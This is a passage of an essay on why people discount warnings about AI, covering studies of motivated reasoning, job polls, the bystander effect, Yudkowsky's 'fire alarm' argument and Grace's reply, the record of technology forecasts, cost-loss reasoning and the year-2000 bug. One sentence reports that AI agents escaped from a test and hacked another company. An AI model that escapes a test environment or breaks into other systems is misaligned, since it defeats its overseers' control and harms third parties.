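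That fits Meikle's explanation, since people had something to reject only when the result put computers ahead of humans. However, these 318 also received the most extreme results. A participant who had said humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and had guessed a growth rate of 100 percent a year, read that computers would be about a trillion times more intelligent than humans. He could reasonably decide that his growth rate had been a bad guess or would not last for 50 years. The chimpanzee group also saw huge numbers, but theirs compared computers with a less intelligent animal.

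In Study 5, participants read four forecasts, including one that by 2060 computers or robots would be able to do most tasks humans can do today. One group read only the forecasts. For a second group, Meikle added a good consequence, which for the 2060 forecast was the freedom for people to pursue their passions. For a third, he added a bad one, such as mass unemployment. Before rating how much they agreed with each forecast, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true. The good consequences made no difference (average agreement was 4.15, compared with 4.16 for the forecasts alone), but the bad consequences lowered agreement by half a point.

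The rules of probability require some of this drop in agreement, because an added detail can't make a forecast more likely and usually makes it less so. The good consequences should then have lowered agreement too, which counts in Meikle's favour, but they followed more directly from the forecasts. If every car on the road in 2040 drives itself, passengers can obviously sleep or watch films. The bad consequence was that governments would forbid people to drive, which doesn't follow. Mass unemployment is also open to doubt on economic grounds. When tractors replaced farm workers, most of those workers' children found other jobs, and someone may expect that to happen again without wishful thinking.

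A better test would have some participants write about a good consequence and others about a bad one, then have everyone rate the same forecast, stated without any consequences. Any difference in ratings then couldn't come from the content of the forecast.

Study 6 tested whether disliking a conclusion makes exponential growth bias worse. Meikle told participants that by 2018 computers would replace or help humans in 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States, and that this number would then rise each year by 50,000, by 10 percent or by 50 percent. Participants wrote about the good or bad consequences of such a world, then rated a statement that computers would replace or help humans in essentially all jobs by a certain year. The unwelcome version of the statement also mentioned poverty, and the welcome version mentioned prosperity.

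If people are especially prone to underestimate fast growth when they dislike where it leads, the gap between the two versions should have widened as growth sped up. Meikle found no significant widening. He suggests the sample may have been too small, which is possible, since each of the six groups had only about 150 people. The study provides no evidence that the two biases reinforce each other.

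The years in the statements are another problem. They were 4516 for the slowest growth, 2101 for 10 percent and 2055 for 50 percent. The first two fit Meikle's figures, but 50,000 jobs growing by 50 percent a year would reach 111 million in 2037, pass 125 million within the following year and come to about 160 billion by 2055. A participant who did the calculation would have found the statement too cautious, which may have hidden part of the effect Meikle was looking for. Participants agreed less with the fast-growth statement than with the slow one (3.63 versus 3.99), but a person could easily believe that computers will transform all work within 2,500 years and doubt that they will do it by 2055. "Replacing" workers is also a stronger claim than "helping" them.

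Even if motives caused all these differences, the effects were small. If people from the two groups in Study 4 were paired at random, the one who had read about chimpanzees would agree more in only about 54 of 100 pairs. In Study 5, the one who had read the bare forecast would agree more in about 61 of 100 pairs. All the averages were within a point of the middle of the scale, so participants mostly hesitated over the unwelcome forecasts rather than rejecting them.

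Meikle and Bonner returned to the subject in a short 2024 article, *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas press release describes two experiments and reports that people rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, as in Study 4. It also quotes a question about how positive people feel about AI equalling human intelligence 20 years from now. That question appears in none of the dissertation's six studies, so the article seems to combine a version of Study 4 with newer work. The release does not mention the consequences and job forecasts of Studies 5 and 6.

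### Misreading a table about AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) avoided some of these difficulties by asking questions that had a correct answer. In the first experiment, 1,692 Germans saw a table about applications for parking permits. In one version, 348 applicants were satisfied with the work of human clerks and 98 were not, while 202 were satisfied with an automated AI system and 41 were not. The AI did better, with 83 percent of applicants satisfied, against 78 percent for the clerks, but a reader who compared only the numbers of satisfied people would choose the clerks. In another version, the researchers swapped the figures so that the clerks did better. A control group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

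Participants had already answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Compared with the control group, they were more than 20 percentage points less likely to choose the correct answer when it strongly contradicted their attitude, and about 20 points more likely when it strongly matched. In the control group, attitudes to AI made no difference. A second experiment with 2,464 people produced similar results for the safety of self-driving cars. With a table about predicting which prisoners would reoffend, people were less accurate when the result was unwelcome, but not significantly more accurate when it was welcome.

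This is better evidence than Meikle's that attitudes distort how people read facts about AI, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. But it doesn't prove that wishes cause the distortion. In the parking experiment, only 52 percent answered correctly, barely better than chance. Some participants probably couldn't work out the answer and fell back on what they already believed about AI. The questionnaire covered beliefs, such as whether AI makes many errors, as well as feelings, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

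People who disliked AI tended to misread a table in which it did better, and people who liked AI tended to misread one in which it did worse. Such a bias would make some people underestimate what AI can do and others overestimate it. The tables concerned AI's present performance, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Polls about AI and jobs seem to show motivated reasoning in daily life. According to Meikle, Gallup found in 2018 that three quarters of Americans were optimistic about how AI would affect their lives. Nearly as many expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created, but most did not expect to lose their own.

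A similar gap appears in newer polls. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But in a separate Pew survey of workers, published the same year, only 32 percent thought that AI at work would mean fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. The gap was smaller in YouGov's June 2026 poll, in which workers were only slightly more likely to say that AI could do most other people's jobs than that it could do their own. That question was about what AI can do, though, and employers may not decide whom to keep on that basis alone.

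These results don't prove that workers are fooling themselves. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four fifths of workers would have been right to say that theirs was safe. To find a bias, pollsters would have to ask for numbers. Suppose 1,000 workers in a typical mix of occupations expect AI to eliminate 20 percent of jobs, but each sees only a 5 percent chance of losing their own. The first estimate implies that about 200 of them will lose their jobs, and the second implies about 50, so at least one must be wrong. Most polls ask only whether people are worried or expect to lose their jobs, so they can't reveal this kind of inconsistency.

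Even a real inconsistency could reflect differences in knowledge rather than wishful thinking. A nurse knows how much of her day she spends calming frightened patients, but she may picture an accountant as someone who only adds up figures, and the accountant may picture her job just as crudely. Weinstein's students partly corrected this kind of ignorance by reading each other's lists. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people about a job they used to do. Former accountants know what the work involves but no longer have a salary to lose, so if they rated accounting just as safe as current accountants do, knowledge would be the likelier explanation.

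Workers may also have become less confident about themselves. CNA reported that in June 2026, half of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. This isn't comparable with the 2018 question, because a household includes spouses and grown children, and fearing something is not the same as expecting it. But when half the public has this fear, it is hard to say that the public ignores unwelcome news about its own future.

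### Why is the public gloomier than the experts?

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, which is hard to explain if people generally reject unwelcome conclusions about it. In the 2025 Pew report, 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts, and LEAP later found a gap in the same direction. The Gallup result that Meikle cites in support of his theory also counts against its broader form. He predicted that people would accept rapid progress but reject its unpleasant implications, and gave mass unemployment as his first example. Yet most of Gallup's respondents accepted that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, though they may have made an exception for themselves.

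The public may want something different from what Meikle assumed. Someone who dislikes AI companies or fears for her profession may want AI to fail. She could doubt its test results, as the sceptical Germans misread their tables, and still readily believe reports of the damage it does. That would be consistent with the public expecting slower progress and fewer benefits than experts do. The affect heuristic also predicts that people who dislike AI will expect few benefits, along with high harm. But it does not easily explain LEAP's finding that the public thought a major AI disaster less likely than the experts did, since a general dislike should have raised that estimate.

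A theory that can attribute either pessimism or optimism to a wish explains very little unless researchers first establish what people want. Meikle assumed that everyone would dislike the same futures, and Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes that mixed wishes with beliefs. A survey could first ask people which outcomes they hope for and how likely they think each is. It could then give everyone the same new evidence and record whose estimates change.

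### Motives of developers and investors

Experts can also be swayed by what they want to be true. Meikle notes that the AI researchers whose forecasts he used for comparison may have been too optimistic, because many of them were working on the problems they were asked about. In Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge risks, points to evidence that even expert scientists sometimes judge findings by whether they like the conclusion. Davies and Roy-Stang reviewed biases that could affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. Their review doesn't measure these biases, but it suggests experiments to test whether they operate as predicted.

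There is good evidence that having a stake in an outcome can distort a forecast. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments in which students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case file and predicted how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The students playing the plaintiff predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant. Roles were assigned at random, so the students' earlier beliefs can't explain the difference. When students learned their role only after reading the file, 6 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent when they learned it beforehand.

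An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a much larger stake than these students, which gives her a motive to believe both that its models will soon be very capable and that they will be safe. Investors have a similar motive, and those who bought internet shares in 1999 expected far too much revenue. But a safety researcher's career depends partly on the danger being real, and a critic known for dismissing AI has something to lose if it succeeds.

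In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts underestimated AI progress on all four benchmarks. If wishful thinking had inflated their expectations, their forecasts should have been too high. Most of these experts did not work for AI companies, so the result doesn't rule out wishful thinking among developers or investors. It also can't show whether experts worry too little about harm, because most of the harms they were asked about lie decades ahead.

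## Waiting for other people to react

People with no stake in AI and no preference about how it turns out may still dismiss a warning because nobody around them looks worried. One form of this is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately share a doubt, each hides it, and each concludes from the others' behaviour that nobody else has it. In a possible emergency, people hide their concern to avoid looking foolish, then check how others are reacting and see that everyone else looks calm too.

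Suppose three people smell something burning, and each privately puts the chance of a fire at 30 percent. Each assumes that another person would look calm 90 percent of the time without a fire, but only half the time with one. After seeing two calm faces, each should lower the estimate to (0.3 × 0.5²) / (0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.9²), or about 12 percent. This calculation is correct given the assumption, but the assumption is wrong because the other two are hiding the same unease. If people look equally calm whether or not there is a fire, their calm is no evidence, and everyone should have stayed at 30 percent.

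### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire in a room, then piped in smoke through a vent. Of the students sitting alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. According to a textbook page from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the other groups did nothing even after smoke had filled the room.

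If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in 38 percent of groups. That percentage is imprecise because there were only eight groups, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

In interviews, the students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't say they had been afraid of looking silly, and almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, quotes the researchers' account of these interviews in an essay on the experiment.

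The students may have been hiding their fear from the interviewer or from themselves. Latané and Darley thought it more likely that the calm of the others had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. The difference matters for warnings about AI because, unlike people who are hiding a worry, people who have concluded that nothing is wrong have no reason to speak up once it seems safe.

Embarrassment can't explain everything these researchers found. In an earlier study of theirs, people reacted more slowly to an emergency when others were also witnessing it, even though the others could not see their response. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act first. Yudkowsky lists it in *Bystander Apathy* as one of two main causes.

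Grace also asks why we assume that the groups were wrong. There was no fire, so the students who stayed in their seats were right. Three people have more evidence between them than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. But this defence works only if group members share what they have noticed, and the students mostly kept it to themselves.

### When bystanders do help

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled the many experiments that followed and confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present. According to *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, they found a weaker effect when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was there, or when helping could get someone hurt. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of Floyd's killing by a Minneapolis policeman in front of a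 crowd in 2020, draws a stronger conclusion from the same analysis, stating that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse.

They also cite a study of security-camera footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten violent or aggressive incidents. The podcast Skeptoid adds that somebody was most likely to help when the most people were around. Someone in a crowd can be likely to help even if each person is hesitant. If each of ten bystanders has only a 20 percent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The finding therefore doesn't quite overturn the textbook account, though Skeptoid suggests it does.

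Groups in the smoke experiment did worse than people who were alone, but the footage challenges the idea that groups as a whole are passive. The most likely reason for the difference is that a fight is easy to recognise. People can see that one man is hitting another without checking how others react. Smoke from a vent could be several things, and most signs of danger from AI are ambiguous in the same way.

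### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false, yet people who would sit through smoke leave when the alarm rings. He explained this by common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. People who hesitate over smoke believe they are unsure about the fire, but in his view they are unsure what the others will think of them.

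No AI result could do the same, he argued, because people can always explain it away, often with good reason. Researchers don't know in advance which tasks require general intelligence, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those with an unexpected shortcut, as chess had. He thought AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, was a better sign of general progress. But he admitted that anyone could argue that Go had merely turned out to be easy too.

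Some leading researchers had said they would not believe AGI was close until they could see how to build it with their present tools, stopped finding their work difficult, or were impressed by a machine's intelligence in conversation. Yudkowsky thought all three signs would come too late to serve as a warning. For example, the work will feel difficult until AGI is built, because companies pay researchers to do what is still hard.

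He also suspected that much of the experts' calm was for show. At a conference where famous researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively mentioned a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored between 50 and 60 percent, and within months one had reached about 70. But the silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because a person can have good general reasons to think AGI is distant without being able to name, on the spot, a particular feat that will take more than two years.

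Yudkowsky's other example was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, published by Grace and her colleagues in 2017. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast was 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that respondents were saying what sounded respectable. Readers of his essay suggested instead that those asked about occupations may have put "all occupations" much later to stay consistent with the dates they had first given for particular jobs.

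Yudkowsky suggested a test for readers who feel too uncertain to act on a 50 percent chance of AGI by a certain year. They imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepted, at least tentatively, that fear of being judged makes people too slow to react, but she doubted that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stay in the room even though an alarm is ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, then leave readily when someone in a vest tells them to. Grace thought alarms work partly by waking people who are asleep and by making an unbearable noise. They also often have the backing of an authority such as a university, so students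 can leave to avoid trouble without seeming afraid.

Research on evacuations supports Grace's doubts to some extent. The review *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* describes cinema experiments in which people who stayed put could influence others to stay. But her own evidence that people ignore alarms consists largely of two films and a collection of tweets, and the tweets are a skewed sample because people who calmly leave a building rarely tweet about it.

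She also doubted that anyone is waiting for an alarm about AI. In her experience, concern grows in small steps, as each person who speaks makes it less awkward for the next. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. She gave the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists worried about the chemicals known as CFCs, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and several countries then banned some uses, although no single event had convinced everybody.

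Yudkowsky thought people should act now because they will never feel sure. Grace thought the absence of an alarm gives people no reason to act on a danger they don't otherwise believe in. She advised them to keep weighing the evidence and to correct for people's tendency to sound calm in conversation. In a comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of her essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the rarity of alarms is itself bad news, because without them a group may never reach common knowledge of a danger.

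How much this waiting matters depends on how fast the danger grows. Chemists published a warning about CFCs in 1974, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. Gradual persuasion may be enough if people also have 13 years to respond to AI, but even a healthy discussion could finish too late if the decisive advances come within a year or two.

Grace also noticed that fear isn't the only thing people are shy about showing. She finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public, or to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, as to show fear. People may just dislike standing out. For experts, the risk is often seeming eccentric, which can harm a career more than seeming frightened.

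### What academics would put in print

AI researcher Andrew Critch describes this pressure in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction). In 2018 he was drafting a long paper on how AI research could reduce that risk. He recalls that getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of it was "like pulling teeth" because they were afraid of looking weird. He says this struggle was a major reason he cut his university post to about one day a week in 2022.

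The draft included a section on the biases that could lead developers to misjudge a dangerous system, such as the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, then decided not to be named on the paper. The co-author objected that AI researchers wouldn't know enough cognitive science to follow the section. That may have been the real reason, so this cut is weak evidence of embarrassment. Some of the reluctant academics may also have thought the risk too small to mention.

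Anonymous surveys can help separate disagreement from shyness. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to AI destroying the world or doing something equally bad. If half of a profession privately thinks a danger is at least that likely, but its members hesitate to mention it in print, they are behaving much like the students in the smoke. The comparison is loose, though, because Critch's colleagues were not the people surveyed.

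### Did the public warnings prove Yudkowsky wrong?

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, saying publicly what Critch had struggled to get into a paper. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded within two weeks with proposals for governing AI worldwide. Critch thinks the statement led at least some more people to take the problem seriously.

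Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before AGI, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about the end of life on Earth. Some prominent researchers still do, but an academic who mentions extinction today can point to colleagues and company heads who have said the same. If people kept quiet because they feared looking odd, they now have much less reason to fear it.

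He was closer to the truth about AI results. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory page, gives the example of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed that human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but no such agreement emerged. A year later, AI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, and poll results barely changed.

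The conversation changed mainly because respected people spoke out. Grace had suggested this in 2021, when she wrote that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. However, ChatGPT had recently been released and may have persuaded some of the 2023 signatories, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the signatories' reputations.

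The statement did not create common knowledge even in Washington. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that the public and policymakers often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it. Fisher and Severini point out that Guterres presented the warning as the view of experts in general, although experts disagreed about whether AGI would transform society at all. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed those who warned as naive or self-interested. Unlike the students in the smoke, these people openly disagree, and learning what the others think won't resolve their disagreement.

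In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September the heads of leading companies also called for a slower pace. These statements probably mattered more inside the industry than to the public, since most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. An engineer who sees her colleagues' names on a letter learns that others share her doubts, and she is unlikely to look foolish for repeating what her chief executive has said.

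Policy has changed less steadily than talk. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A US executive order issued the month before required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. Letters from employees and chief executives' calls for a slower pace are not legally binding.

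The warnings also didn't change the companies' reasons for racing. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, whereas a student who walks out of a smoky room loses nothing if the others stay. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is imminent itself creates pressure to get there first. Protesters have therefore asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Such a hedged demand can rally only so many people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Even if every company knew the others were worried, they could all carry on, each waiting for the rest to stop.

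Social pressure can also make people sound more alarmed than they are. When Grace asked her Twitter followers, a sizable minority said they feared being judged for taking too few precautions more often than for taking too many. She also observed that a worry can become a sign of belonging to one political side, whose members then have no reason to play it down. In a company whose head has called for a slower pace, employees who think the danger is exaggerated may now be the ones who keep quiet, and colleagues who count signatures will overestimate how many people agree with them.

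## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

A person can doubt a warning about AI without being biased or following the crowd. Most promised revolutions in technology never arrive and many alarms are false, so a doubter may be giving the warning the weight it deserves. That depends on how often such predictions come true. Whether to take precautions anyway also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

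### How often technology forecasts come true

Krugman thought only about a third of the 100 innovations in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, had arrived. For Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 percent received an average rating of at least "good", the threshold for passing. The business use of computers and satellite broadcasts received at home got some of the best ratings, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining got some of the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of such forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though they also wrote in the book that they were not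 trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts from government documents and other publications. Each forecast named an event and a year, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, early or late. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to predictions made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents that the funder Open Philanthropy had chosen partly for their rigour.

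Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works from the 1990s that described the weapons and equipment of 2020. They kept five, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and extracted 81 specific statements, such as the prediction that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit.

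| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Event within the 30% margin | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Event within the 30% margin | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 years or more ahead | Event within the 30% margin | 37% |
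| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | Technology available by 2020, even if only as an experiment | Average score of 76% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if any country had a tested prototype, sold it or used it on trial, so a robot scout that hardly any army had bought would count. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, and some of the statements they scored predicted that a technology would not arrive. A score of 76 percent therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the promised weapons changed warfare.

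None of these samples is drawn at random from all predictions, either. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055. A forecast such as "robotics will become more important" is too vague to be proved wrong, so this kind of test excludes it.

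Fye and colleagues found that predicted events came early about as often as they came late. The comparison covers only events that have happened, so it cannot show that forecasters are unbiased. It leaves out predictions that have not come true at all, such as human hibernation. When these failures are included, forecasters overpromised more often than they underpromised, which supports the public's scepticism.

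But all these studies start from a list of predictions, so they can't count technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a more profound limitation than any problem with their scoring. It matters a lot here because a technology that surprised everyone is the clearest case of underestimation.

Forecasts about computers have also been much more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 87 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for technologies with physical effects, such as guns and armour. The economist John Kay similarly concluded that someone projecting from past trends in 1966 would have greatly overestimated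 progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated only electronics. A sceptic who judges AI by the record of all technologies repeats Krugman's mistake with the internet. The record of computing is a better guide, though it mostly shows whether a device came to exist and shows little about how it changed society.

The method behind a prediction also matters. In Mullins's study, 48 percent of forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded, compared with 16 percent of those based on asking experts, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best for predicting when. A researcher's claim that AI will one day do most jobs therefore deserves more trust than a claim about the year it will happen.

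### Revolutions that stalled

From 1957 the US government planned to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, under a programme called Project Plowshare. A single test in Nevada in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth, but it also spread fallout over several states. The government ended the programme in 1977, after 27 tests, without digging a harbour.

From 1976, Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound. But it burned a lot of fuel for its roughly 100 seats, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. People who expected Concorde to replace ordinary jets were wrong, even though engineers had been right about what it could do.

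AI has its own history of false alarms, and people who ignored two of them in the 1960s were right for decades. In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that automated machines would soon produce almost everything with little human labour, breaking the link between jobs and incomes. US unemployment was then a little over 5 percent, and it fell to about 3.5 percent by 1969. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

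Simon may still turn out to have been early rather than wrong. Albright's panel had a separate rating for predictions that might yet come true, and nobody can know in advance which stalled technologies belong in that category. A long history of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt the next announced date, but a weaker reason to think the technology will never arrive.

### Why the famous mistakes mislead

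Lists of failed predictions are poor evidence of how often sceptics are wrong, because correct dismissals, such as those of nuclear excavation, are seldom collected. Someone who dismissed 100 heralded technologies, of which five succeeded, would be right 95 times, but a collector of foolish predictions would quote only the five mistakes. Clarke worked from dismissals that had failed, and the best-known quotations, from Watson and Olsen, are doubtful or lack their context. The internet sceptics are famous because the internet succeeded, and few people would remember a columnist who had attacked videotex.

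Failed promises, such as the flying car, can become famous just as mistaken doubts can. People remember the most embarrassing examples of both, so famous cases can't show how often doubters are right.

Hindsight bias makes doubters who were wrong look worse than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some weren't told how the war ended, while each of the other groups was told that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. Those who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a peace settlement, the average was 12 percent among those who didn't know the ending and 27 percent among those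 told that it had happened.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the story people thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. Likewise, a reader who knows that people now shop online will find it hard to see how reasonable it was in 1995 to object that there was no safe way to pay.

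Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who once doubted the internet may therefore sincerely remember expecting it, and learn nothing from the mistake. The bias also makes sceptics look more perceptive than they were, because anyone who knows that Concorde lost money can easily think its failure was obvious from the start.

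### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

Some invented numbers show how far a sceptical public could be right. Suppose 1 in 20 heralded technologies proves transformative. Suppose also that people issue serious warnings about 90 percent of those, and about 30 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 heralded technologies, the counts are:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 45 | 5 | 50 |
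| Not transformative | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Nearly every transformative technology had a warning, but only 45 of the 330 warnings, or about 14 percent, are right. A person who answers each warning with "that probably won't happen" is therefore correct 86 percent of the time. A warning is still informative because it raises the chance that the technology will be transformative from 5 percent to 14 percent. A second, equally reliable warning would raise that chance to about 32 percent if it were fully independent, but would add nothing if it merely repeated the first.

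Whether to act is a separate question. Meteorologists use a simple rule for it, called the cost-loss model. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the chance of the loss is p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C every time. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / L.

If the loss is twenty times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent, and a 14 percent chance is well above that. Suppose each precaution costs $1 million and each loss $20 million, and every transformative technology causes the loss unless someone prevents it. Acting on all 330 warnings costs $330 million, and ignoring them costs 45 × $20 million, or $900 million. Acting on every warning therefore saves $570 million, even though 285 of the precautions are wasted. A person can believe each time that nothing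 will happen and still be right to pay for the precaution. Rabi's objection to Fermi's 10 percent follows the same reasoning.

Whether to act on a warning depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents the loss only a third of the time, acting on every warning saves $300 million and costs $330 million, so a sensible person would do nothing. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 15 percent, instead of 5, to justify acting. Many transformative technologies never cause the disaster people fear. If only half would, the chance of disaster after a warning is about 7 percent, which justifies a precaution that always works but not one that works a third of the time.

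The rule gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. If L is human extinction, C/L is so small that almost any story about the end of the world seems to justify almost any precaution. But precautions can also cause large losses, as a ban on AI research would if it delayed a cure for a common disease. A tiny probability that somebody made up for the sake of argument is also much less reliable than one based on a record of similar cases. The rule works best for comparing moderate precautions against dangers that people can estimate at least roughly.

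Governments often prepare for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the arrival of human-level AI with a crisis over Taiwan. Defence planners disagree about the probability of such a crisis, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and would be serious. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat human-level AI in the same way, and decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider.

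### The year-2000 problem

A successful precaution can also make a good warning look foolish. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated age by subtracting the birth year from the current year would subtract 70 from 00 and give a 30-year-old's age as minus 70. In 1993 the engineer Peter de Jager warned about the problem in an article called "Doomsday 2000". Companies and governments spent years on repairs, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on and planes kept flying, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

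The year 2000 bug caused real failures. A few days before the new year, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they could not handle dates in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures show what could happen when someone missed a faulty program, but not that power grids or air traffic control would have collapsed without repairs.

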